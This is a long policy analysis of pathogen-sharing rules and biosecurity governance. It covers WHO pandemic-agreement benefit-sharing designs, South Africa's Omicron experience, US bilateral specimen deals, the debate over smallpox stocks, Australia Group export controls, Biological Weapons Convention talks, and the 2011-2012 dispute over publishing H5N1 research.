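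The practical weakness is free riding. Suppose two companies each make 500 million doses of a vaccine and can sell them for $10 each. One has signed a contract to donate 10% of its doses, which costs it $500 million in lost sales, plus any discount it gives on another 10%. The other developed its vaccine from a publicly available genetic sequence without signing a contract, so it sells every dose at full price. The first company has little reason to sign again unless signing brings something valuable, such as early access to samples.

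Flu vaccine makers need the WHO to keep sending them new viruses, but a company that can make a vaccine for another disease from one published sequence does not depend on the WHO for samples.

### What the contracts would have to fix

Both designs rely on contracts between manufacturers and the WHO, so much can depend on the terms. Morich and colleagues report that under the PIP contracts, many vaccine makers have agreed to donate 8% of production and reserve 2% at affordable prices, which is within the range the Framework allows. Some of the contracts' terms are confidential.

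The force majeure clauses are more troubling. Some contracts count pandemic influenza among the events that excuse a company from its obligations, so a company could argue that the pandemic for which it had promised vaccine released it from that promise.

Strobeyko, who wrote the section on contracts in the *Snapshot*, wants the annex to rule this out. He also proposes standard terms on liability and disputes, with some flexibility over what each company contributes. He doubts that the WHO could regularly take large companies to court or arbitration, so he would start with mediation and suspend access for companies that don't comply. Suspension would work better under the federated model than under the hybrid one, where a suspended company could still use open databases.

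### Attaching the duty to product approval

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an American group that campaigns on access to medicines, wants to separate manufacturers' obligations entirely from access to pathogens. Under its proposal, the annex would require governments to ask every manufacturer that registers or sells a pandemic product for proof of a binding agreement with the WHO on access to that product. Researchers could then share samples and sequences quickly, without first settling what a future vaccine maker would owe.

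This is a form of decoupling, but unlike the Cali Fund's voluntary payments, the contract would be a condition of selling a product. The free rider in the example above would have to sign too, whether it got its sequence from a WHO node, an open database or its own laboratory, so no regulator would have to trace where the sequence came from.

The proposal depends on governments with large markets requiring the contract. If only small or poor countries did so, a company might not register its product there, and their people would lose access to it. The EU could make the rule effective because few vaccine makers would want to give up its market, but it has favoured voluntary contracts so far. The United States has left the WHO and is unlikely to make American companies sign with it.

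Governments would also need to have the contracts in place before a pandemic. During one, health ministers would find it very hard to keep an effective vaccine off the market just because its maker had not signed. Companies would know this and could hold out for better terms.

Supplying countries may also dislike losing the power to refuse access to a company that has promised nothing, and having to trust richer governments to enforce the rule for them. Even so, KEI's proposal deals with free riding better than either of the July designs, because companies can get a sequence in many ways but can't legally sell a vaccine without approval.

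### Which pathogens count, and when countries must report them

The draft annex covers any pathogen that could spread continuously among people and cause a pandemic emergency. Negotiators had disagreed over whether to list the pathogens by name or judge each by its risk. In September 2026 they moved towards doing both, with a list for known threats and a set of criteria for new ones, according to the Third World Network account *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). Governments had not yet discussed the contents of either.

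Countries were still arguing over whether to define the term as "including" the listed and newly assessed pathogens or as "comprised of" them. Most developed countries wanted "including", which could also cover other pathogens. Many developing countries preferred "comprised of", because they would then know exactly what they had to share and which products companies owed in return.

The same interests shape the argument over diseases that cause serious outbreaks but are unlikely to cause a pandemic. Some developed countries wanted access to these pathogens but would not promise vaccines or other products during smaller emergencies. A delegate from a developing country told the Third World Network that if a pathogen was dangerous enough to share, its supplier should also receive benefits at that stage. A set-aside that starts only in a pandemic would not help a country with an Ebola outbreak.

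Governments broadly agree on what a country should do after discovering a pathogen with pandemic potential. It would assess the pathogen, notify the WHO and make samples and sequences available through authorised laboratories, with an identifier attached. Governments haven't agreed to make these steps compulsory. Many countries, particularly developed ones, want notification within 24 hours of identifying the pathogen. The EU fears that a government might not report one because nobody was ill yet.

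The International Health Regulations already set a 24-hour limit, but it starts only after a country has assessed an event that might become an international emergency. The new duty could start with the discovery of a virus in a remote bat colony. Countries with many such animals say they should first be able to assess whether a virus threatens people. That request is fair, but without a time limit on the assessment, a government could delay indefinitely.

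### What South Africa faced after reporting Omicron

Governments have reason to fear early reporting. In November 2021 scientists in southern Africa found a heavily mutated variant of the COVID-19 virus, which the WHO soon named Omicron, and shared its sequences publicly. South Africa reported the variant to the WHO on 24 November. The next day, after South African officials announced the discovery, Britain said it would stop flights from six countries in the region. The United States barred most travellers from eight countries from 29 November, and many other governments imposed similar bans.

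The WHO had advised against blanket travel bans. Dutch laboratories soon found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, so it had been in Europe before South Africa reported it. South Africa's government complained that other countries were punishing it for being good at detecting variants. The bans hit its tourism industry just before the Christmas season, and scientists there warned that cancelled flights were delaying the chemicals they needed for more sequencing. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month.

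The warning gave other countries time to prepare, but southern Africa suffered for giving it. At the time, fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, partly because richer countries had bought so much of the early supply.

The case is weaker evidence about what governments will do next time. South Africa shared the information even though earlier variants had led to travel bans, and its scientists kept publishing sequences afterwards. Reports that other governments have delayed or never made are hard to count, but a health minister deciding whether to announce a new virus would remember what happened to South Africa.

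Neither July design removes this deterrent. Both promise products to countries in need, but they don't compensate a country for lost trade and tourism or limit travel bans. The International Health Regulations require governments to justify measures that seriously disrupt travel, but the WHO can't make them lift a ban. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours would therefore expose a country to these losses sooner without reducing them.

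### Anonymous access and biosecurity

The argument over anonymous access is mostly about benefits. More than 80 developing countries want databases to register users and have them accept an agreement, so that the WHO can find a company that owes it vaccine. In *User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS says developing countries*, Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026) saw growing support for this in July. The EU wants to keep open databases, some of which require no registration. GISAID has shown that scientists will use a database where they have to give their names, but that they may come into conflict with whoever runs it.

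Registration also matters for security. The annex would speed up the circulation of pathogens that could kill very large numbers of people, and Article 12 calls for a system that is safe as well as fair. With anonymous downloads, nobody can check who is collecting the sequences of several dangerous viruses. The African proposal would ban anonymous use, log every query, restrict access according to risk and make each host responsible for breaches. Someone who broke into one node would get only the data stored there.

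A person can register under a false name, or name a real employer and still have bad intentions, so registration has to come with some vetting. Vetting takes time, which researchers lack in an outbreak. The new rules also could not recall the many pathogen sequences that are already public.

The Africa Group goes further, stating that its design would make it "structurally impossible" for automated systems to take in the data wholesale. Whether that is true depends on which results a node releases. If a developer could train an AI model on a node's sequences and keep the weights, it would gain much of what it could have learned by downloading them. Nodes would need a rule on training, and someone would have to check the results before release.

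### The American specimen deals

While these talks continued, the Trump administration began negotiating five-year health agreements with individual countries, most of them in Africa. It started in late 2025, after closing the US aid agency, USAID. Think Global Health's *Tracking the "America First" Bilateral Health Agreements* counted 35 signatories by 29 September 2026. The agreements covered at least $24.2 billion in health spending, of which the recipient countries were to pay about 40%.

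At least nine African countries have also agreed to share health data and specimens. The terms in Zimba (2026), *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal without patient data*, an Associated Press report, differ sharply from those of the Pandemic Agreement:

| | Pandemic Agreement | American agreements |
|---|---|---|
| When countries must share | Not yet agreed | Within five days of a request |
| Who receives the material | Depends on the design governments choose | The US government, which may pass it to up to ten unnamed American organisations |
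| Products for suppliers | A target of 20% of production in a pandemic, at least half of it free, for distribution by need | Products the country pays for, subject to available funds and after American domestic needs |

In practice, these countries get health aid in return. The aid pays for clinics and medicines now, whereas the Pandemic Agreement offers a share of vaccines in a future pandemic. A government that has just lost much of its American funding may reasonably prefer the aid. It may also have little choice. A human rights assessment in June raised concerns that the United States was using health aid to extract favourable terms.

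Zimbabwe rejected a deal in February 2026, partly because the country would have supplied raw material for research with no assurance of getting the resulting products. The United States announced in September that it had ended all health assistance to Zimbabwe. Local media reported that Namibia rejected some of the clauses, and the United States said that it would phase out funding for Namibia's HIV programme. Neither government publicly linked the phase-out to the disagreement over the clauses.

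Zambia got a better result, signing on 8 October after its health minister announced that the agreement contained no duty to share specimens and no clauses on individual patients' data. He said the United States would provide $1.5 billion over five years. Malawi, by contrast, signed an agreement in August to share specimens and sequencing data quickly, though its health ministry promised that no data would leave without authorisation (Mwale (2026), in *Malawi, US finalise specimen deal, allay fears*). So the United States will sometimes drop the clauses, but a country that refuses them takes a serious risk.

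The deals weaken the Africa Group's position in Geneva, because it is asking companies to sign contracts for access to data that some of its members have promised to the United States on easier terms. Morich and colleagues also report experts' fears that dependence on American aid could limit a country's freedom to share data with regional or WHO networks. Sending specimens undermines the federated model too, since an American laboratory that receives a sample can sequence it and publish the result, whatever the rules at the supplying country's node.

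The American bilateral deals may also have hardened that position. Their terms don't guarantee vaccines, as developing countries want the annex to do, and Zimbabwe's stated reason for refusing closely matches the Africa Group's argument in Geneva. But no delegation has shown that a bilateral deal changed its vote or its proposals, and the talks were already moving slowly before most of the deals existed.

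An American company that received a virus this way would owe the WHO nothing unless it chose to sign a contract. Under KEI's proposal, it would have to sign one before selling the resulting vaccine in any country that applied the rule.

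## Smallpox stocks and export controls on pathogens

The WHO Pandemic Agreement would speed up the exchange of pathogens. Governments restrict access to smallpox instead. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may hold the virus. Many countries also require export licences for dozens of other dangerous organisms, and they coordinate their rules through an informal forum called the Australia Group. Some of the countries outside these arrangements object that a few states are deciding what everyone else may have.

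### From 75 laboratories to two

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. A WHO vaccination campaign ended its natural spread in 1977, and most countries then stopped vaccinating. If the virus escaped from a laboratory, it could therefore start an epidemic among people with little or no immunity.

In the mid-1970s nobody knew how many laboratories had the smallpox virus. According to *Smallpox and its eradication*, a history of the campaign, WHO staff wrote to governments and to 823 virus laboratories, and searched medical journals for papers by people who had worked with it. They learned of 75 laboratories with stocks and asked most of them to destroy the virus or send it to a reference laboratory. By the end of 1977, 18 laboratories still had it.

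In 1978 the smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, infecting two people and killing one. Five of the eight European laboratories that still had stocks gave them up by the end of 1979. In 1980 the World Health Assembly urged every country to destroy its stocks or transfer them to one of four approved centres. Tucker (2009) points out in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that the WHO had no power to check whether countries had complied, so it had to take governments at their word.

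South Africa was the last country to give up its smallpox virus. It was politically isolated, and its health officials feared they would struggle to diagnose a suspected case without the virus. The virologist Keith Dumbell then gave them fragments of the virus's DNA, which cannot cause an infection. *Post-eradication operations* reports that this eased their fears, and the government destroyed its stocks in December 1983.

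That left smallpox stocks only at the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. In 1994 Russia moved its collection to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, without first getting the WHO's approval. By 2009 Atlanta had 451 samples and Vector had 691.

Most countries lost little by giving up their stocks of smallpox virus. The disease was gone, and manufacturers made the vaccine from a related, milder virus, so health ministries had almost no use for the smallpox virus itself. Influenza vaccine makers, by contrast, need new viruses every year.

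### Inspections and research permits

Since 2007 the Assembly has required the WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years and publish the reports, with sensitive details removed. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes an international team that uses a European standard covering 16 elements of laboratory risk management. The inspectors usually come after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory for yearly maintenance. This lets them into areas that are hard to enter while live virus is in use, but they see less of the laboratory's daily work.

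Inspectors visited Atlanta in April and May 2026, even though the United States had left the WHO. They found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a follow-up plan, according to WHO (2026). Inspections have not always followed the two-year rule. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic.

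The inspectors' mandate covers only the two authorised laboratories, so they do not search either country for other stocks. The host government remains responsible for safety, and WHO included a disclaimer saying so in its report on Atlanta in 2017.

Scientists at the two laboratories need permission for each project that uses live smallpox virus (variola). Under a 1999 resolution, a project must offer a direct benefit to public health, have a time limit, and make its results public. The Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research, a WHO committee of outside experts, reviews the proposals. The WHO's secretariat then gives approval. In 2018 it approved ten continuing projects.

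The WHO's rules also bar any other laboratory from holding more than 20% of the virus's genome, and bar anyone from genetically engineering the virus or trying to produce live virus from DNA. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that the 20% rule was one of a set of proposals, some of them controversial among researchers, and would also let laboratories around the world work with fragments of that size. The WHO cannot enforce any of these rules, which are recommendations that governments are supposed to write into their own laws.

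### Whether to destroy the last stocks

WHO advisers first recommended destroying the remaining virus 40 years ago, and governments have put it off ever since:

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1986 | WHO advisers recommend destruction in October 1987 |
| 1990 | Advisers recommend destruction by the end of 1993, once scientists have sequenced the virus |
| 1996 | The Assembly sets a date of 30 June 1999 |
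| 1999 | The Assembly allows research until the end of 2002 |
| 2002 | The Assembly extends the research without a new date |
| 2011 | The Assembly postpones the question for three years |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus, with a review by 2029 |

The World Health Assembly's resolution *Smallpox eradication* (2002) still called the extension "temporary". In 2011 the United States wanted a five-year delay, while Iran led the countries that wanted the stocks destroyed. KFF, an American health policy organisation, described two days of heated debate before the Assembly settled on three years.

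Protests from scientists and slow sequencing caused the first delays. A more serious reason for delay was what Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, told the CIA. He said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced tons of smallpox virus as a weapon, and that Vector had taken part. The CIA later obtained circumstantial evidence of undeclared stocks in several countries, possibly including Iran, Iraq and North Korea.

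People who want to keep the virus argue that these hidden stocks are the main danger, and that destroying the official ones would do nothing about them. Responding to a smallpox attack would take better drugs, tests and vaccines, and developing those may require live virus. Some add that scientists may need the virus for reasons nobody can yet foresee.

The research helped produce tecovirimat, the first drug against smallpox, which American regulators approved in 2018. Many countries have since used smallpox countermeasures against mpox, a related disease that caused international emergencies in 2022 and 2024.

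But not all of this work requires live smallpox virus. In 2018 most of the advisory committee saw no need for it in vaccine development beyond the studies already approved, and members disagreed about whether diagnostic tests required it. Most did want it to develop antiviral drugs, including a second one that worked differently from tecovirimat. By late 2024 Russia had approved another drug, and the committee recommended developing more. WHO's *Progress reports* mentions rare cases of resistance to tecovirimat in mpox patients, a good reason to want alternatives. But if research continues for as long as another useful drug could be developed, it will have no natural end.

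Supporters of destroying the stocks worry about a laboratory accident or a theft by an insider. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Supporters also argue that once the official stocks were gone, governments could treat any possession of smallpox as a crime against humanity. The rule would be clear, but nobody could verify that everyone had obeyed it. Even if both laboratories destroyed their collections, they could not prove that no sample had left earlier.

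Another objection is that two countries may keep a virus that others may not have. Dozens of laboratories gave up their smallpox stocks, while the United States and Russia, which both once had biological weapons programmes, kept theirs. Supporters of destruction say the two countries only hold the stocks in trust for the world. In 2007, while Indonesia was claiming rights over H5N1, the WHO asked countries that had handed over smallpox collections whether they still owned them. Seven countries replied, and one said it did.

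Some critics also suspect that the United States keeps the virus as a military deterrent. Defenders of the United States reply that President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 and that a treaty now bans them. That reply is fair for the United States but less reassuring about Russia, because the Soviet Union made smallpox weapons while it belonged to the same treaty.

Letting more countries work with the virus would be fairer, but every additional scientist with access would add to the risk of an accident or theft. The objection is therefore a better argument for destroying the stocks than for sharing them.

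In January 2024 Thailand told the WHO's executive board that the virus should be destroyed, and that until then the countries that wanted to keep it should pay for cheap vaccines and other products for developing countries (WHO's *Provisional summary record of the eleventh meeting* (2024)). The 1999 resolution had promised all members fair access to the results of the research. But the head of the WHO's emergencies programme told the same meeting that poorer countries had not had the same tests, vaccines and treatments for mpox as rich ones. In 2019 the WHO's smallpox vaccine reserve had 2.8 million doses and pledges of 27 million more, together only about 5% of the 600 to 700 million doses in the world's stockpiles.

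The policy expert Jonathan Tucker advised the United States to agree to destroy its smallpox virus stocks, or at least all but a remnant of them, in CIDRAP's *Expert says US should agree to destroy smallpox virus stocks* (2011). Mpox has since strengthened the case for keeping the virus. The WHO's advisory committee unanimously supported keeping it for research, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, and the World Health Assembly agreed in 2024. At the January board meeting, African countries, which had suffered most from mpox, asked for better tests and vaccines and for inspections to continue, but did not call for destruction.

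### Forgotten vials and synthetic DNA

The WHO's search for laboratories with the virus missed some. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. In 2014 staff preparing to move a US government laboratory found 16 vials from the 1950s in a storage room, as The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reported. Six contained live virus, including a strain that scientists had not seen before. Experts in Atlanta sequenced the virus, then destroyed it in front of WHO witnesses.

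The United States runs one of the two authorised laboratories and had strong reason to find these vials sooner. If it could overlook live smallpox for decades, other countries may have done so too, without intending to deceive anyone.

Synthetic DNA has done more to reduce the value of keeping smallpox stocks locked up. In 1990 WHO advisers wanted scientists to sequence the virus before destroying it, so that the surviving record would make destruction acceptable. Some of those sequences are now public, and by 2016 the WHO acknowledged that laboratories could use such information to create the virus. Smallpox could therefore be recreated even after the stocks were destroyed.

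In 2017 the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA while working on a safer vaccine. A policy paper, *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017), argued that this brought the return of smallpox a step closer.

Some supporters of keeping the smallpox stocks conclude that destroying them would be pointless now that the virus can be synthesized. Their opponents think synthesis makes a complete ban on possession more urgent. Guarding the stocks is still worthwhile, because stealing the virus could spare someone the difficult work of making it. In 2024, Russia also asked for measures against illegal use of the published sequences.

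### Two duties in one treaty

Confining most other pathogens to a few locked laboratories would be impractical because hospitals, universities and vaccine makers need organisms such as the anthrax bacterium to develop tests and treatments. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but allows work with the same organisms for peaceful purposes.

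Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids members from transferring biological weapons, or the materials for them, to anyone, and from helping anyone make them. Article X gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. It also requires them to apply the treaty in a way that doesn't hamper one another's economic development.

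The two articles are formally consistent, since one is about weapons and the other about peaceful use, but an exporter often can't tell which use a buyer intends. Suppose a state laboratory orders a large fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, to make animal vaccines. The same tank could grow bacteria for a weapon. If the exporting country approves the sale and has misjudged the buyer, it may have helped to build a weapon. If it refuses a buyer who only wanted to make vaccines, it has denied another member technology it had a right to seek. The treaty has no body that decides such cases, so the exporting government decides for itself.

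### How the Australia Group works

Fifteen countries began meeting as the Australia Group in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The group now has 43 members, including the European Union. It has no treaty and cannot issue or refuse export licences. Its members agree on common lists of items that each will control. The lists cover human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, biological equipment, and chemicals and equipment that could be used to make chemical weapons.

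New items on the lists come under multilateral control only once the members have changed their own rules, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that licenses such exports. In December 2024, for example, the United States added automated machines for making peptides (short chains of amino acids) to its controls and revised those on botulinum toxins (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*). National export law can also cover information. The Netherlands applied it to a bird flu paper in 2012, and the United States applied it to two AI models in 2026.

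A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government, which considers who the buyer is, how the buyer plans to use the item and whether the buyer might pass it on. If the government refuses, it tells the other members. They have promised to consult it before approving essentially the same sale, to stop buyers from trying one member after another until one agrees.

Countries can adopt the group's lists without joining it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research organisation, names Kazakhstan as the only country that has formally done so. China, Russia, Iran and Brazil have neither joined the group nor formally adopted its lists.

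### The charge of discrimination

Iran, Cuba and other non-aligned countries have long called this system discriminatory. Members of the Australia Group and countries outside it have accepted the same ban on biological weapons, yet the group writes lists that affect both. A country that is refused a licence cannot appeal to an international body. Critics also suspect that political rivalry influences refusals. An American government report, *Biological Agents and Associated Equipment and Technology* (2006), describes the controls as serving "U.S. foreign policy interests" in opposing biological weapons.

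Group members answer that Article III makes each of them responsible for its own exports, so they can't hand the decision to a committee that includes the buyers. They add that a licence requirement is not a ban. The Australia Group presents licensing as a way to let legitimate trade "proceed unfettered", because companies know in advance which sales need approval. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to have controls on materials for biological weapons, which makes it hard to argue that export licences are illegitimate in themselves. The group is also less Western than it was, with India, a leading developing country, having joined in 2018.

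These replies justify licences but not the lack of independent review for buyers. A government could keep the final decision and still give reasons for a refusal, or let a panel under the Convention examine a pattern of refusals. Exporting governments resist this partly because their reasons may be based on secret intelligence.

Iraq's purchases in the 1980s are some evidence that the controls were needed. It bought anthrax and other bacteria from an American culture collection, under export licences, and used some of the strains in its weapons programme. The Australia Group did not yet have a list of pathogens. Common lists and shared information about suspicious buyers would have given governments a better chance of stopping those sales, though Iraq might have found the bacteria elsewhere.

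It is much harder to measure what the controls have achieved since. Few countries are known to have built biological weapons, but the treaty's ban, the weapons' limited military use and fear of retaliation may also explain that. The harm caused by the controls is just as uncertain, because members tell one another about refusals without publishing a full record, and there is no public count of the vaccines or research projects that refusals delayed. Some buyers may not apply because they expect a refusal. Others can turn to suppliers in China or another country outside the group, which limits both the harm to honest buyers and the protection against dishonest ones.

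### The talks in Geneva

The Convention has no inspectors and no formal system for verifying that members obey it. Negotiations on a binding protocol to strengthen it collapsed in 2001. In 2022 its members set up a working group to try again, with a mandate that includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations (2026)). The group decides by consensus and must report to a review conference in 2027.

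Its draft report would create two new bodies. One would help members cooperate on peaceful biology, as Article X requires, and the other would advise them on new science. Delegates have made the two texts match because countries that care mainly about one will not accept it without the other. The chair opened the August 2026 session by pointing to new viruses that scientists had designed with AI and urged delegates not to waste time.

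CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, says delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of the session. Guthrie thought the dispute over sanctions and export restrictions was probably the hardest one left. Importing countries wanted a way to challenge export refusals, and exporters wanted to keep the decision to themselves. Delegates agreed on a paragraph that recalled what earlier conferences had said about restrictions on transfers, but left part of it open.

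They also disagreed about how to pay for cooperation. Early proposals would have funded it from compulsory contributions by members, but negotiators made the contributions voluntary to win consensus. The United States then objected to accepting money from donors outside the treaty, such as the EU. That objection made the Netherlands doubt that it would contribute either.

The draft would set up another working group to discuss verification, but it does not propose inspections. In August governments were still arguing over what that group could consider and whether any result could be legally binding. The United States questioned the binding language, and India wanted any system to apply equally to every member. Russia and Iran had objected to the draft in earlier sessions.

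The working group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum might be better for strengthening controls on biological weapons. He thought the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans their use. It has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could strengthen investigations under it without promising to exchange technology. Countries that want that exchange would then lose much of their bargaining power.

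## The 2011–2012 dispute over publishing H5N1 research

In late 2011 the United States government tried to restrict information, whereas the rules on smallpox and exports mostly govern organisms and equipment. The government asked two journals to leave key details out of studies on whether H5N1 bird flu could spread between mammals, and promised to find a way to give the full text to people who legitimately needed it. It never found one, and in 2012 the journals published revised versions of both papers without the proposed cuts.

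### The request to the journals

Health officials had long feared that H5N1 would spread easily between people, but nobody knew whether it could. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, submitted his team's paper to the American journal *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, of the University of Wisconsin, submitted his to the British journal *Nature*.

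According to Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014), White House security staff saw the manuscripts and took their concerns to the health department. The department turned to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on which Ehrlich, a retired judge, served.

The government announced the board's advice on 20 December 2011 in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. This was only a request, because the government had no authority over what the journals printed.

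Board members defended their advice in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had voted for the recommendation unanimously and called it unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared that someone could use the papers to make a virus that would cause a deadlier pandemic than the one in 1918. They argued that governments could prepare for H5N1 to adapt to mammals without knowing exactly how the scientists had made it do so.

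NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) recounts that the editors would consider removing details from the papers only if flu researchers and health officials could still get them. The compromise therefore depended on a system for secure access that did not yet exist, though NIH had said that the government was working on one for people with "a legitimate need".

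### Who could read the full papers

The government first had to decide who qualified. The head of a national influenza centre was an obvious choice. A vaccine company, a veterinary laboratory in a country on poor terms with the United States, or a young scientist new to influenza would be harder to judge. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for American lawmakers, pointed out that the system would have to assess future researchers as well as current ones. Somebody would therefore have to run it for years.

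Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international channel for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". If an American agency decided who could read them, other governments might resent having to apply to it. The WHO knew the world's flu laboratories, but it could not punish a scientist who leaked them.

It was also unclear whether the reader, the reader's employer or the agency that had approved the request would be liable if the reader passed the details on and somebody misused them. Leaks would be hard to prevent in any case, since scientists routinely discuss unfinished work at conferences. Many flu researchers had already seen these papers, as the biodefence expert Richard Ebright noted in Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The teams had also used familiar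 methods, so a specialist could probably have worked out what the editors had removed.

Freedom-of-information law was another difficulty. Anyone may ask an American federal agency for its records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. Classified documents are exempt, but these papers were unclassified, so an agency holding the full versions would have needed other legal grounds to refuse a request. Classifying them would have solved this but would also have shut out most of the foreign scientists who were supposed to see them.

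Export-control law caused the most immediate trouble, because restricting the papers for safety made it harder to send them to the health officials who were meant to have them. The United States exempts basic research from export licences as long as scientists share it openly. When the two teams agreed to limit access, they lost that exemption, and both American and Dutch controls applied, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). American law can treat showing controlled information to a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export. Foreign experts at the board's next meeting needed special licences to read the papers, and they had to return their printed copies.

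Some of these problems could probably be solved. The Congressional Research Service noted that the government already vets scientists who handle dangerous pathogens and restricts access to other documents, and it thought enough federal investment might produce a workable system. But officials were trying to design one in a few months for papers that were already written.

### Indonesia's virus

Fouchier's team had worked with an H5N1 strain from Indonesia. Governments had ended the dispute over that country's samples by adopting the PIP Framework only seven months before the board's announcement. Under the American plan, Indonesian scientists might have needed a foreign government's permission to read about research on their own country's virus.

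On 30 December 2011 the WHO warned that the H5N1 research must not undermine the Framework. It acknowledged that both teams had received their viruses before the Framework existed, so the new duty to involve the supplying country's scientists had not applied to them. This was unlikely to reassure a government deciding whether to send its next sample. The Congressional Research Service described a concern that supplying countries would see the restrictions as contrary to the Framework and share fewer viruses.

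The plan could in principle have included Indonesia, where people were dying of H5N1 and health officials needed the details as much as anyone. But *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, a later paper on horsepox research, argues that American export controls would have kept the H5N1 findings from the WHO's international influenza partners. Even with a licence, Indonesia would have depended on the goodwill of American officials.

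### The Geneva meeting and the board's second vote

The WHO invited 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012 to discuss the papers. They included Fouchier, Kawaoka, their American funders and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. The group agreed that nobody could set up an access system quickly enough. Most of its members wanted the journals to publish in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), two Americans, Paul Keim and Anthony Fauci, did not support full publication. Keim was the NSABB's acting chair, and Fauci headed the NIH institute that had paid for the research.

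Peter Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, told CIDRAP that the group was likely to oppose restrictions because so many of its members were scientists and the WHO wanted to protect its fragile virus-sharing agreement. He thought society, not "experts who have a horse in the race", should decide how much risk to accept. His criticism of the group's membership is fair, although protecting virus sharing was also a legitimate public-health aim.

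The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers and hear a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's after further revision, according to its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). The majority now thought that the papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, partly because the authors had clarified their results. They also expected the findings to help laboratories watch for dangerous strains in nature, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could still help someone misuse the research soon, and doubted that flu surveillance was good enough to benefit much from the paper.

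The lack of an access system also influenced the vote, and WRVO reported that it was a major reason for the reversal. Officials told the board that they had not found a workable system, which seemed to leave a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the board had come to prefer full openness, and its members still urged the government to build an access system for future cases.

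The health secretary accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. In November the NSABB reported that scientists still had no system for sharing such results only with selected readers.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials saw an export licence as their only way to control publication, according to slides on the case from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office. They wanted to use it before Fouchier formally submitted his revised paper, because after that *Science* would have a constitutional right in the United States to print it.

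Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research, and many scientists accused the government of censorship. He applied for the licence under protest. If he had published without one, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012.

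Erasmus Medical Center challenged the export licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that the ruling meant similar studies in the Netherlands would need licences too. An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015, holding that the lower court should never have taken the case because the government had already granted the licence. The appeal judges did not decide whether a government may demand an export licence for a scientific paper.

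### Whether publication was right

In *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill* (Zimmer, 2011), the virologist Vincent Racaniello argued for publication. He wrote that the best experiments often come from little-known scientists who take a fresh interest in a problem. A list of approved readers would tend to exclude these scientists, because they have no record in the field to show that they need the information.

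*Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favoured publishing in full. Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012) reported that *Nature*'s editors then decided not to redact papers or limit their distribution in future. The editors of *Science* still wanted an international system for sharing sensitive results. A government that built such a system would therefore need the cooperation of journals that disagreed about whether to use it.

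Keim had argued for restriction in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, saying that "the worst-case scenarios here are just enormous." Nobody can withdraw a method once it is published, so a small chance of a pandemic could outweigh a likely but modest gain in surveillance. Michael Osterholm, a board member who supported publishing only Kawaoka's paper, complained to NIH that a flawed review had led to a flawed decision.

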